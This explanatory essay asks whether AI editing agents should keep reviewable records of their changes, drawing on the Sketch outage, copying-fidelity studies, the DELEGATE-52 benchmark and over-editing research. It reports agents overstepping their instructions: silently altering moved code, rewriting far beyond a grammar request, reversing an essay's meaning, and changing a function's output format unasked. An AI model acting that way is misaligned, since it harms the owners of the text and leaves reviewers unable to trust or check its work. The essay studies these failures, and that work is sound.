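# Should AI agents that rewrite other people's documents and code keep a reviewable record of their edits?

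## What a silent change is, and what a record of edits shows

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to open and edit files, run programs and complete tasks with little supervision. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, estimating at each step which token is most likely to come next. Companies now give agents a lot of work on existing text, such as refactoring a program (restructuring its code without changing what it does), merging two versions of a handbook, or updating a policy to comply with a new law. In these jobs, the finished file should keep most of the original text, which someone else wrote and a person is still responsible for.

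A person using a word processor moves a paragraph by cutting and pasting, so the words stay the same whether or not the person understood them. Agents often write the paragraph out again instead. They can get a word wrong as they do so, and the wrong word tends to look as natural as the right one. This raises the question of whether agents that rewrite other people's documents and code should keep a record of their edits that a person can review, and when such a record is worth the effort.

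### One word in a moved block

In July 2025 the service at sketch.dev, whose engineers made boldsoftware's coding agent *Sketch*, went down. An agent had been refactoring some of the service's code. When it moved a block from one file to another, it changed one word, from `break` to `continue`.

Both words are commands for use inside a loop, a stretch of code that a program repeats. `break` ends the loop, while `continue` abandons the current round and starts the next one. The following is a simplified illustration of why that matters, not Sketch's own source:

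```
for each account:
    repeat:
        request the next page of results
        if the request fails:
            # log the error and continue with the other accounts
            log the error
            break              (after the move: continue)
        if that was the last page, stop repeating
```

With `break`, the program logs a failed request once and moves on to the next account. With `continue`, it returns to the top of the inner loop and makes the same request again, failing and logging the error endlessly. In *LLM Coding Integrity Breach* (Schneier on Security, 2025), security technologist Bruce Schneier described a real case in which replacing `break` with `continue` turned an error-logging statement into an infinite loop, which crashed the system.

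A human reviewer had read the change before it went live and had missed it. Running the program would not necessarily have helped, since the altered line only matters once something else has gone wrong. (Programmers often skip tests for error handling, as one commenter under Schneier's post pointed out, because the code is easy to read and the tests for it can be convoluted.)

The engineers wanted transcription, which means carrying existing text or code over with its content unchanged. For one word they got reinterpretation, which means producing new wording or code from an understanding of the original, so the content may change. Reinterpretation is fine when someone asks for it, for example by requesting a clearer version of a clumsy clause. The harm at Sketch came from a reinterpreted word in a transcription job, with nothing to distinguish it from the words around it. This was a silent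 change, meaning a change of content that nobody asked for and that neither the presentation of the edit nor the agent's report points out.

A "silent" change can still be visible. The word `continue` was on the reviewer's screen. To understand how a person can look straight at such a change and miss it, you have to know what a reviewer's screen looks like.

### How a moved block reaches the reviewer

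Programmers usually check a colleague's work by reading a diff rather than the whole file. A diff is a computed list of the lines that differ between two versions of a file, with a minus sign (usually in red) before each removed line and a plus sign (usually in green) before each added one. Programmers save their work in commits, each of which records one step in the project's history with its diff, its author's name and a short message about its purpose. When a set of commits is ready, the author opens a pull request, a proposal to add them to the shared code, and other people read the combined diff before they approve the request.

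In office work, the nearest equivalent of a diff is tracked changes in a word processor. The program strikes through deletions, underlines insertions, and attaches a name and a time. But it logs these changes while the writer is typing, whereas a diff comes from comparing two versions afterward. A diff therefore doesn't show how a passage got from one place to another, or whether someone pasted or retyped it.

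Nor does an ordinary diff have a notation for "moved". If forty lines go from one file to another, the diff consists of forty deleted lines in the first file and forty inserted lines in the second. Cut down to the lines that matter, the illustration above would look like this:

```
old file
-            log the error
-            break

new file
+            log the error
+            continue
```

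The discrepancy is easy to spot here because the two fragments are close together, but in a real pull request hundreds of lines may lie between them. The diff shows every line of the block in red in one place and green in the other, whether or not its content changed, so the colors don't help a reviewer find the one line that did. In their post-mortem, which Davi Ottenheimer quotes at length in *Let AI Dangle* on the blog flyingpenguin, the engineers complained that important changes get lost in "a sea of green and red" that is otherwise mostly identical. Git, which they used to keep their history, can recognize a whole file that someone has moved and altered, but they found that it did not do the same for a passage inside a file (some diff tools do detect moved blocks).

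The engineers also said they had run into this kind of error long before language models. Agents made it more likely. A human programmer moves a block of code by cutting and pasting it, so any alteration after that is deliberate. The agent instead wrote one patch to delete the old lines and another to insert new ones, and it had to generate the inserted lines afresh. A reviewer who skims a moved block is assuming, probably without thinking about it, that the author pasted it. That assumption was fairly safe with human colleagues but is less safe with an agent that retypes the block, so the engineers later gave their agent a clipboard.

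### Why a copy comes out wrong

The engineers attributed the change to a conflict between two tendencies in the model. The tendency to copy favored `break`, the word in the source, while the tendency to predict the likeliest next word favored `continue`, because a nearby comment (a note for human readers, which the computer ignores) contained that word. This explanation is tentative, since it was made after the fact and covers a single incident, but some experimental work bears on it.

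It is fairly clear that comments can influence a model in this way. *CodeCrash* (2025), a study of misleading text in code, includes a case in which GPT-4o had to predict the output of a short function whose comments falsely stated that its main step had no effect. The model traced the execution correctly and reached the right output, but then gave an answer that fitted the comments. It never mentioned the comments in its written reasoning. This support is indirect, because GPT-4o is an old model by now and predicting an output is a different task from copying.

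Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Copying Is Hard*, came closer to measuring the contest itself. At every step a model gives each possible token a score. They took the score of the correct token, the one in the source, and subtracted the highest score among all the others:

margin = score(source token) − highest score(any other token)

A model that picks the top-scoring token copies correctly only when the margin is positive. In Qwen3-8B, a small open model, most correctly copied tokens had a wide margin, and the errors clustered around zero. In one example, the model was copying a long random key and got every neighboring token right, but wrote "Ipv" for "IPv" because the margin dipped just below zero there. The team then trained an add-on that, among other things, nudges the scores when the margin is near zero. It raised Qwen3-8B's rate of exact copies from 60% to 77%, and nearly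 all of the gain disappeared when the nudging was removed. Many copying errors therefore seem to happen at near-ties, and a comment that repeats the rival word would probably produce one.

Larger models reproduce text more accurately but still make errors. The strongest model Zhang and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reproduced 97% of code passages exactly but only 56% of contract clauses. The contract figure understates how accurately the model copies text, because the model also had to find the right clause, stop at the right place and fit the text into a structured format. A copy that ended a sentence early counted as a miss, just as one with an altered word did.

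A rival explanation doesn't require a misleading comment. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to copy strings made of only two symbols. In one test, they repeated a block of four to ten symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then flipped some symbols at random. The more of the repetition they left intact, the less often the models copied the string exactly. Their explanation is that a model finds its place in the source partly by looking for a stretch that resembles what it has just written, so when the source has many similar stretches, it can lose its place and continue from the wrong one.

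Wen and colleagues deliberately chose hard strings of ones and zeros, which ordinary documents don't resemble. But programs contain many near-identical error-handling blocks, some ending in `break` and some in `continue`, and contracts contain many near-identical clauses. Either mechanism, or both, could have caused the Sketch error, so a team that tidied up its comments would remove only one of the two possible causes.

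These errors become more likely as the text gets longer. If a model copies each item correctly with probability *q*, it copies a list of *N* items without any error with probability *q*<sup>*N*</sup>. At 99.9% per item, a list of 500 comes out perfect about 61% of the time. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found a steeper decline when they had eleven open models copy long decimal numbers into a Python program. With 100 numbers, 909 of 2,200 runs were perfect. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 runs were perfect. Several of these models were small or old, and some outputs may have hit a length limit, so these results are a poor guide to what a current agent would do. The study's point about detection should hold up better, because a program in which one constant is missing or has a wrong digit still runs and prints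 a total that doesn't look odd.

### Copying, rewording and changing the substance

Prose is more complicated than the Sketch case because people often want the words to change. Suppose a security policy includes the line "Employees must report a lost laptop within 24 hours." An agent reorganizing the policy could do any of the following with that line.

| Kind of edit | Result | What it takes to check it |
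|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Employees must report a lost laptop within 24 hours. | A character-by-character comparison, which a computer can do |
| Rewording meant to keep the meaning | If you lose your laptop, you must tell us within 24 hours. | A reader who knows what the rule is for |
| Substantive change | Employees should report a lost laptop within 24 hours. | Someone with the authority to change the rule |

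The substantive change is the smallest on the page. It swaps one word and turns a duty into a recommendation, while the harmless-looking rewording replaces most of the sentence. (Whether the rewording is harmless is a matter of judgment, because "you" might include a contractor who reads the policy and "employees" does not.) A reviewer who goes by the amount of red and green will therefore focus on the wrong edits. It would help to know which kind of edit each passage was meant to get, because a silent change is usually an edit of one kind that passes for another, as at Sketch, where a substantive change passed for a copy.

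In a California appeal, *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a substantive change passed for a rewording. The lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, told the Daily Journal that he had drafted the appeal himself and then asked ChatGPT to make the writing look more professional. According to LAist, he said he did not know that it would add case citations or make things up. A law blog at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025) reports that the court found 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated and imposed a $10,000 sanction. The other side apparently had not noticed the fabrications either, which was partly why the court refused to award them attorney fees.

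This was a chatbot in 2023, not an agent, and present models are much better. Mostafavi also admitted that he had looked at "the format, not the content" before filing, and no record can help a person who does not read it. But to find the invented quotations in the polished brief, he would have had to reread all of it and check every authority. A comparison with his own draft would have shown any quotation that ChatGPT had added as an insertion where he had asked only for better wording.

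### What changed, and who changed it

Edit provenance is a record of what each passage was before an edit, what changed, and which person, model or tool changed it. The record has two parts, the change itself and its attribution. A commit has room for both, but either can be recorded without the other. Much of the argument that followed the Sketch outage was about which of them matters more.

The engineers wanted better ways to see and prevent the change. Ottenheimer, writing on flyingpenguin, thought this was the wrong lesson. Humans had reviewed, merged and deployed the code, and in his view none of them had taken responsibility for it. He wanted a named person to vouch for every AI-generated change, with light review for trivial edits such as formatting and heavier review for changes to a program's logic. He thought that forcing the agent to copy byte for byte would give up the capabilities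 that make such tools valuable, and compared it to responding to a car accident by lowering every speed limit to 5 mph.

He is right that a diff with no name attached leaves nobody to ask why the text changed. The rest of the argument is weaker. An agent asked to move a block gives up nothing its task requires by copying the block exactly. More seriously, the scheme of light and heavy review works only if someone knows what kind of change was made. Changing `break` to `continue` alters a program's logic, and would have gone to the heavier review if anyone had known it was there, but the reviewer took it for part of a move. A name on the approval would have settled whom to blame for the outage, but would not have made the changed word easier to see. Schneier classed the incident as a failure of "processing integrity" and thought that specific patches could fix this exact error, while the larger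 problem remained much harder.

The problem is worse when the text belongs to someone else. An author who has an agent rework their own draft remembers what it was meant to do, and has some chance of noticing a sentence that no longer does it. But suppose an operations team has an agent tidy up the company's policies, and it changes "must" to "should" in the line about laptops. The person who ran the agent may not know that an insurer demanded the "must". The compliance officer does know, but was not there for the edit and will have to explain it when a laptop goes missing. Without a record, the officer would have to compare the whole policy with the old version after every such edit to find the change. A record that marks every comma and every moved paragraph alike would not help much, and the officer would probably skim it, as the reviewer at Sketch did.

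## How much documents change when agents edit them

The policy with the lost "must" is an invented case, and the Sketch outage is a single real one. Whether a record of edits is worth its cost depends partly on how often agents damage text they should have preserved, and this is awkward to measure. Once an agent has reorganized a handbook, there is usually no correct version of the new handbook to compare it with. (Anyone who had one would not have needed the agent.)

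Philippe Laban, Tobias Schnabel and Jennifer Neville of Microsoft Research avoided this problem in April 2026 with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, for long editing jobs delegated to a model. They told the model to make an edit, then told it to reverse the edit. A model that does both perfectly ends up with the original document, which can therefore serve as the answer key.

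### Edits that should cancel out

Suppose the document is an accounting ledger. The forward instruction might ask the model to split it into a separate file for each expense category, and the inverse instruction might ask it to merge those files back into one ledger. Splitting would normally lose the original order of the entries, so such an instruction also tells the model to record that order so the edit can be reversed.

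Each instruction counts as one interaction, and each pair of instructions as one round trip. In the main experiment, a document went through ten round trips, or 20 interactions, which rotated through five to ten different pairs of instructions. The model had no memory of earlier interactions, so it could not look up the original version of a figure it had previously got wrong. A colleague who takes over a file next month can't do so either, unless someone has kept the old version.

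The "52" in the name is the number of domains, or kinds of document, which range from Python programs, ledgers and recipes to chess games, music notation and crystallography files. Most domains have six work environments, for a total of 310. A work environment consists of a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, a set of reversible edits, and a few related files that the edits do not need. Laban and colleagues ran 19 models and scored each with a reconstruction score:

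RS@*k* = 100 × average of sim(*s*, *ŝ<sub>k</sub>*)

Here *s* is the original document, *ŝ<sub>k</sub>* is the version after *k* interactions, and sim is their similarity, from 0 to 1. The average is over the work environments. A perfect model would score 100 at every *k*.

To compute sim, the researchers wrote a parser for each domain that breaks a file into its parts, such as the ingredients and steps of a recipe. A scoring function then compares the parts of the two versions. The parsers ignore harmless differences, such as extra spaces and different styles of quotation mark, which a character-by-character comparison would penalize. To check that the parsers did not ignore too much, the researchers deleted pieces of each document. If they removed *K* of its *N* blocks, the score had to fall to 1 − *K*/*N* or lower, so a ledger that has lost a fifth of its entries cannot score above 80%.

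Writing parsers for 52 kinds of file is a lot of work, so the researchers tested a simpler method. They had GPT 5.4 read both versions and rate how well the content had survived. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the parser scores (1 would mean that both put the outputs in the same order). The correlation fell to 0.47 among outputs of roughly the same length as the original, where size alone can't reveal a loss. The model judges tended to be too generous because a document with serious errors still looked much like the original.

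### A few large failures

After 20 interactions, the three strongest models had lost about a quarter of the score on average. The table compares their results with those of two older models. A "large failure" is a single round trip that lowers the score by ten points or more.

| Model | Score after 20 interactions | Runs with at least one large failure | Share of total loss that came from large failures |
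|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.9 | 38% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.1 | 50% | 86% |
| GPT 5.4 | 71.5 | 55% | 81% |
| GPT 5.2 | 66.1 | 61% | 83% |
| GPT 4o | 14.7 | 96% | 96% |

Python programs were the main exception. *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a clarification that the same three researchers at Microsoft Research published in May, reports an average loss of under 1% for Python. This may be because models get a lot of training on code, where a computer can check the result. Teams still have reason to read their Python agents' diffs, because a file that scores above 99 can contain a wrong word like the one that took down Sketch's service.

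A score of 75 does not mean that a quarter of every document is wrong. In most runs Gemini 3.1 Pro never had a large failure at all, and in the remaining runs it usually lost a lot at once. A short calculation shows how much this matters. Gemini scored 96.8 after one round trip. If each later round trip had kept the same proportion of what was left, ten of them would have given

0.968<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.72

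or a score of about 72, well below the 80.9 that the researchers observed. The same sum for GPT 5.4, which scored 94.3 after one round trip, predicts about 56, against an observed 71.5.

Part of the gap arises because compounding an average assumes that every document decays at the same rate. Suppose instead that four in five documents came through every round trip intact, while the rest kept only 84% of their content each time. The average would still be 96.8 after one round trip, but after ten it would be about 83, with most documents intact and the rest mostly lost. These proportions are invented, but the real runs were uneven in a similar way. Repetition probably explains some of the remaining gap, since a document with five pairs of instructions went through each pair twice. When the researchers gave GPT 5.4 the same pair ten times, it finished about 20 points higher than when the pairs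 varied.

The average score is therefore a poor guide to how closely an agent should be checked. A reviewer who samples a few edits will probably find them clean and may conclude that the agent is reliable. The stronger models in the study had their large failures later and in fewer round trips than the weaker ones, though they did not make fewer small errors. This gives people more time to get used to trusting the models.

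The kind of damage changed too. For 38 of the domains, the researchers could count the parts of a document before and after, and they used the counts to divide the loss in two:

coverage = min(parts returned ÷ parts in the original, 1)

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − sim

If a ledger of 100 entries comes back with 90, and its similarity to the original is 0.70, deletion accounts for 0.10 of the loss and corruption for 0.20. In the weakest models, such as GPT 4o, deletion made up 70% to 73% of the loss. In Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 it made up only 22% to 27%, so most of the loss was content that was still there but wrong. This method slightly overstates corruption, because when a model replaces an entry with an invented one, the number of entries stays the same and the loss counts as corruption. Corruption is worse than deletion for a reviewer without a record,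 who may notice that ten entries are missing but would need to compare the ledger with the original to find ten altered amounts.

### Longer files, more files and basic tools

GPT 5.4 did worse on longer documents. Laban and colleagues cut a ledger, a calendar, a playlist, a satellite file and a spreadsheet to six different lengths and had the model carry out the same edits on each. At 1,000 tokens, the score fell from 97.3 after one round trip to 91.4 after ten. At 10,000 tokens, it fell from 90.1 to 59.9. Ten thousand tokens is around 7,500 words of English, shorter than many staff handbooks. A quick trial on a short file would greatly overstate how well the same model handles a long one over several months.

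The irrelevant files had a similar delayed effect. Removing these distractor files raised GPT 5.4's score by only 0.4 points after one round trip but by 6.3 points after ten. GPT 5.4's score kept falling over 100 interactions, reaching 58.7, although it fell much less in the second half than in the first.

Prose fared worse than structured files. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, scientific and engineering files scored 97.3 on average and everyday documents 89.9. Files with many repeated phrases also did slightly better than files without them, which seems to contradict Wen and colleagues' finding that a model loses its place among similar stretches of text. The two can probably both be true. Repetitive documents in DELEGATE-52 tend to be tables and records, which a model can handle by rule, whereas Wen and colleagues used strings of symbols that were built to confuse. (Images did worst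 of all. The researchers ran nine image models through the same kind of test on six photographs, and the best finished at about 30.)

All four models tested with tools preserved documents less well than they did without them. The researchers gave them five tools, for reading, writing and deleting files, running Python and declaring the job finished. GPT 5.4 dropped from 71.5 to 68.3 and GPT 4.1 from 49.5 to 40.4. This is the most surprising result, because an agent with tools can open files and run programs, while a model without them has to type out the whole document in its reply. The tools should also have helped with the distractors, because a model could leave irrelevant files unopened, and mostly did.

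The experiment's writing tool replaced a file with whatever the model supplied, so a model that used it had to reproduce the entire file, including lines it had no reason to change. No tool could replace a single sentence or move a block, so the only alternative was to write a Python script that made the change. GPT 5.4 wrote out files itself, rather than using a script, in about half of its runs. The experiment is good evidence that access to files does not protect a document by itself, but weak evidence about agents that have proper editing tools.

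### What the benchmark leaves open

After the paper set off a discussion about whether AI systems were fit for office work, Microsoft Research replied in a clarification that DELEGATE-52 was a stress test of long jobs with little human checking between steps. It said the test did not measure whether a model had completed its task or whether a user would have been satisfied. The researchers repeated that their simple set of tools was not representative of commercial systems, which can reduce the damage with verification steps, better coordination of the work, and software made for a particular kind of file. They put the loss for strong models at roughly 19% to 34% over 20 interactions.

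These limits are fair, and the first follows from the design, because a round trip measures only whether the content survives. A model that makes the forward edit clumsily but reverses it exactly gets a perfect score. The researchers had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 steps, and it classified about 17% of them as carrying out only part of the instruction. A partial edit is usually easier to undo than a complete one, so the scores may slightly overstate how well the models edit. On the other hand, people seldom ask for an edit and then its exact opposite. The two steps give a model two chances to make a mistake, and the score can't show which step caused the damage.

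The remark about commercial systems is harder to assess because the clarification gives no figures for how much of the loss such safeguards prevent. But if a system needs a verification step to keep a ledger intact, that step has to compare the new ledger with the old one, so the system already has most of what it needs for a reviewable record.

A more obvious reason for caution is that later models very likely do better than those in the study. The newest model tested dates from March 2026, and the GPT family's score had risen from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months before that. Newer benchmarks are also closer to ordinary office work. *WordInferBench* (2026) has six agent systems, including Codex with GPT-5.5 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6, edit Word files by any method they choose. It scores the requested edit and the preservation of everything else separately, and an output passes the preservation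 check only if the evaluator finds no difference in any of the other objects it examines. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) introduces a similar benchmark for office files, OfficeEditBench. Separate scores improve on the round trip because they reveal when an agent makes the requested edit but damages something else.

### When the instruction is only to fix the grammar

DELEGATE-52 leaves out the very common request to "improve the writing" because that edit has no inverse, so a round trip can't test it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) instead compares LLM edits with the revisions the human authors made to the same text.

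Abdulhai and colleagues started with 86 essays that university students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student argued for or against self-driving cars, received comments from a human expert, and wrote a second draft. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and a Claude Haiku model. Each prompt told the model to revise the essay generally, make only minimal edits, fix only the grammar, complete the essay, or expand it.

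The models replaced far more of the wording than the students had. The researchers compared how often each word occurred before and after revision using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the frequencies are identical and grows as they diverge. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. General revisions by Claude Haiku, the most restrained of the three models, averaged 0.476, and many of gpt-5-mini's exceeded 0.7. Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40% to 87% more adjectives than the draft and 31% to 56% fewer pronouns, while the students rarely changed any part of speech by more than 5%. Removing "I" from an essay takes away some of the writer's voice, and changing a pronoun in a policy can change whom a rule covers. Over-editing of code, where an agent changes more than the task requires, seems to be the same tendency.

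In one of their examples, a student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which means the opposite. The revised sentence still says that America is not ready, so it no longer makes sense. The model also dropped the "perhaps" and added a condition about efficiency that the student never mentioned.

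One weakness of the experiment is that models given the grammar instruction also received the expert's comments, which suggested changes to claims, evidence and reasoning as well as word choice. Some of the changes may have come from trying to follow both. But the comments cannot explain all of the changes, because when Abdulhai and colleagues repeated the test without them, the models' versions differed even more from the drafts. The experiment also used the small, cheap models in each family, and a frontier model would probably follow a narrow instruction more closely.

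A second experiment bears on whether authors would notice the changes. The researchers asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use gpt-4o-mini as they pleased. Those who had the model write much of the text found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than people without a model found theirs, but they were just as satisfied. Their essays were also more likely to take no side, though participants chose how much to rely on the model, so those with no strong opinion may have relied on it more. Even so, an author's satisfaction with a polished text is not much evidence that it still says what they meant.

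### Does the distance measure meaning or style?

The essay study's main claim is that models change the meaning of what people write, and the researchers relied mostly on embeddings to support it. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. Each list can be treated as a point in space, which makes it possible to measure how far an essay moves when someone revises it. Abdulhai and colleagues reduced the lists to two dimensions and drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision. The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in all directions, while those for the models' revisions were long, even for minimal edits, and nearly parallel. The models' arrows ended in a region that contained no human essays.

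The picture doesn't show in what respect the changes are similar. If an embedding responds to style as well as content, a model that made 86 essays more formal without changing any of their arguments would also produce long parallel arrows.

Some evidence suggests that embeddings do respond to style. In *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025) used the French writer Raymond Queneau's *Exercices de style*, which tells one story about a bus journey in dozens of styles. They took 73 of these versions and 73 very short news items by Félix Fénéon, which cover many topics in a single style. Then they had GPT-4o rewrite the bus stories in Fénéon's style and the news items in Queneau's styles. Two of the resulting four groups of texts told the same bus story and differed mainly in style. They computed embeddings of the texts and had an algorithm sort them into four clusters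 without giving it the group labels.

With mistral-embed, one of the two best embedding models, the clusters matched the groups fairly well, scoring 0.75 out of 1 in English and 0.85 in French. An embedding that registered only the topic could not have separated the two sets of bus stories. The match was weaker for MiniLM, a small model, at 0.60 and 0.39. Abdulhai and colleagues used a close relative of MiniLM for their main figure, though they got similar arrows with a Google embedding model. Length may also have helped the clustering algorithm, because the prompt for the English bus stories limited GPT-4o to under 30 words. The results from Icard and colleagues are therefore a reason to doubt that the arrows show only meaning, but they don't establish how much of the arrows' length is due to style.

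Embeddings can also understate changes. Laban and colleagues tried them in place of their parsers and found that they gave high similarity scores to documents with serious errors, much as the model judges did. Swapping "must" for "should" in a ten-page policy would hardly move its point. A long arrow may therefore reflect only a change of tone, while a reversed conclusion may produce a short one. The essay study firmly establishes that these models rewrote far more than the instruction allowed. The reversed sentence about perks and drawbacks shows that they can change the meaning along with the style, but the arrows don't measure how often that happens.

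A better approach is to check one aspect of meaning directly. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) does this for certainty, the difference between writing that a treatment may help and writing that it helps. Models rewrote texts several times, and a language model judged whether the source or the rewrite sounded more certain. With each round, the rewrites tended to become more certain than the source. In clinical texts, rewrites that had become too certain usually stayed that way, while those that had become too cautious were more likely to become too certain later. The judge was also a model, but comparing certainty is a much narrower task than deciding whether two documents mean the same thing.

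Not every study of repeated editing finds a steady decline. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026), GPT-5.5 refined 50 abstracts of machine-learning papers ten times each, and every abstract stabilized. When the researchers set the model to always choose the most likely next word, it began returning its input unchanged after an average of 2.6 rounds. A Gemini model used as a judge preferred the final versions to the originals and gave every final version a perfect score for technical accuracy.

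This is encouraging, and it fits with DELEGATE-52 better than it first appears to. Laban and colleagues also found that a model repeating the same task does little further harm, and that most of the loss comes from varied tasks. Abstracts are also short, and short documents did well in both studies. The perfect accuracy scores are less reassuring, because model judges gave damaged documents overly high scores in DELEGATE-52. A text that has stopped changing may also have lost some of its meaning, because the stable version includes any changes the model made in the first two rounds. A reviewer who compares the latest version only with the one before it would see no difference, however far both are from what the author wrote.

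## Saying what must stay the same, and getting the model to comply

The models in the essay study rewrote far more than they should have even when told to fix only the grammar. Most instructions are vaguer than that. Someone who asks an agent to "clean up" a policy usually hasn't decided which sentences must stay the same, so the agent has to guess, and the reviewer has nothing to check the guess against.

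Take the security policy with the line about lost laptops. A weak instruction for updating it would be:

> Tidy up the security policy and update it for the new insurance terms.

A stronger one separates exact copying, rewording and changes of substance:

> Reorganize the security policy under the headings in the attached outline.
>
> - Reword the introduction in plain English without changing its meaning.
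> - In section 6, change the deadline for reporting a lost laptop from 24 hours to 12.
> - Copy everything else exactly, including every "must", "should" and "may".
> - If anything else looks wrong, leave it as it is and list it for me at the end.

The third line matters most. The operations team in the earlier example did not know that an insurer had required the word "must", so they could not have listed it as a protected word. If exact copying is the default, they don't need to know. The reviewer can also see from the instruction which kind of check each part needs, and the compliance officer only has to approve the new deadline.

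An instruction like this takes a few minutes to write, which is too long for a two-paragraph email but not for a policy that binds a whole company. It also does little to prevent copying errors, because an agent can know that it should copy a block and still get a word wrong, as probably happened at Sketch. Instructions are more useful against over-editing. The best evidence on this comes from bug fixing, because researchers can use tests to check whether a repair works and then look separately at how much it changed.

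### Sixty lines for a one-line bug

*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) describes a Python function with a boundary that is off by one. Correcting one line makes it pass all five of its tests. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding code to check the inputs, convert number types, mask missing values and resample a curve. Its version passed the same five tests, which required none of these additions. The researchers gave the function to 20 models, five times each. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of lines inserted ranged from 2 to 60, so the size of the repair depended mostly on the model.

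The function was one of 400 in their main experiment. They started with correct solutions from BigCodeBench, an existing set of programming problems with tests, and broke each one in one or two small ways, for example by turning `<` into `<=`, shifting an index by one, or swapping `max` for `min`. They kept a broken function only if it failed its tests. Since they had made the damage themselves, they knew a very small repair that would undo it. Half of the functions needed a change to only one token, and none needed changes to more than two lines. (A token here is a unit of Python code, such as a name, an operator or a bracket.)

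This gave them a way to measure over-editing:

E = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

*C* is the corrupted function, *G* is the known correct repair (G for "gold"), and *M* is the model's repair. The distance *d* between two versions is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other, divided by the length of the longer version. Comments and formatting don't count. *E* is therefore the size of the model's edit minus the size of the edit that was needed.

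Suppose a function has 100 tokens, one of which is wrong. The gold repair replaces that token, so d(G, C) is 0.01. If a model fixes the bug but replaces 20 tokens, d(M, C) is 0.20 and *E* is 0.19. The models in the study averaged 0.195 when told only to fix the function. The average includes only repairs that passed the tests, so a model can't get a low score by doing nothing.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether a count of tokens matches what reviewers think of a change. They showed three experienced developers 100 pairs of working repairs to the same functions, without naming the models. Leaving out ties, most of the developers found the repair with the lower *E* easier to review in 94.8% of pairs and more faithful to the original in 96.9%. The sample was small and the developers were acquaintances of the researchers, but these limitations are unlikely to explain such close agreement. A measure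 of added cognitive complexity, which counts extra branches and nesting, matched the developers' judgments only about 70% of the time.

The researchers also looked at what the unnecessary edits consisted of. They took 530 working repairs with an *E* of at least 0.5 and had GPT-5.5 sort them into overlapping categories. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and about 63% reworked how the function arrived at its result. More worryingly, 35% changed what the function returned or did to other data. (When five models labeled a separate sample, they agreed only moderately on this last category, so the figure is rough.)

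In one case, GPT-5.5 had to repair a function that logged processor usage to a file, one record per line. It fixed the bugs, but it also made the function collect the measurements and write them as a single list at the end. The tests still passed, but another program that read the file line by line would probably have stopped working, and its owner might never have seen the repair. The change was silent, like the one at Sketch, except that here the model was improving the code rather than copying it.

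### The effect of one added clause

The plain request in the experiment ended "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The other version added "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The researchers tested 50 combinations of model and reasoning mode (on or off). The table shows five, all with reasoning on.

| Model | Passed tests, plain request | Passed tests, with added clause | *E*, plain request | *E*, with added clause |
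|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2% | 93.0% | 0.075 | 0.059 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 87.7% | 0.145 | 0.077 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3% | 83.3% | 0.299 | 0.159 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 76.3% | 77.0% | 0.265 | 0.218 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3% | 81.0% | 0.395 | 0.226 |
| Average of all 50 settings | 81.5% | 83.7% | 0.195 | 0.131 |

The clause reduced *E* in every setting and cut the added complexity by about a quarter on average. It also raised the share of functions that passed their tests in 40 of the 50 settings. Smaller edits probably did better because a model that rewrites a function can break parts that were working, even though being free to change anything gives it more ways to reach a working program.

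Zhu and colleagues think that models treat a request to fix a function as a request for robust code, and that the clause corrects the misunderstanding. This seems right, though the wording of the plain request also contributed to the misunderstanding, since a model told to "fix and complete" a function could reasonably conclude that something was missing. The comparison between the two versions is still fair because both included "complete", but a request to fix one named bug might have produced smaller edits even without the clause.

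More specific wording lowered *E* further, at least for Qwen3-14B, the one small model on which the researchers tried several versions. *E* was 0.123 with the plain request, 0.074 with "keep as much of the original code as possible", 0.035 with a request for the smallest possible patch, and 0.024 with a limit of three changed lines. The model fixed 79.3% of the functions under that limit, compared with 81.3% when it was told to locate the bug first and then fix it. The locate-first instruction still brought *E* down to 0.050, which makes it a good choice when the size of the right repair is unknown.

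GPT-5.5 with the clause still had more than twice the *E* of Claude Opus 4.7 without it, so choosing a different model can matter more than improving the instruction.

Neither larger size nor reasoning before answering reliably made models edit less. In a family of Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the larger ones fixed more functions, but *E* rose from 0.108 to 0.127 between the 14-billion and 32-billion versions. With the clause in the request, reasoning made Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 edit less but made DeepSeek V3.2 edit more. Newer models also did not always edit less than older ones. With reasoning off, GPT-5.5 scored 0.299, only slightly better than the much older GPT-4.1 at 0.310. Models released since then may have improved, but these results are a reason to test whether they have.

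### Does an agent with tests do better?

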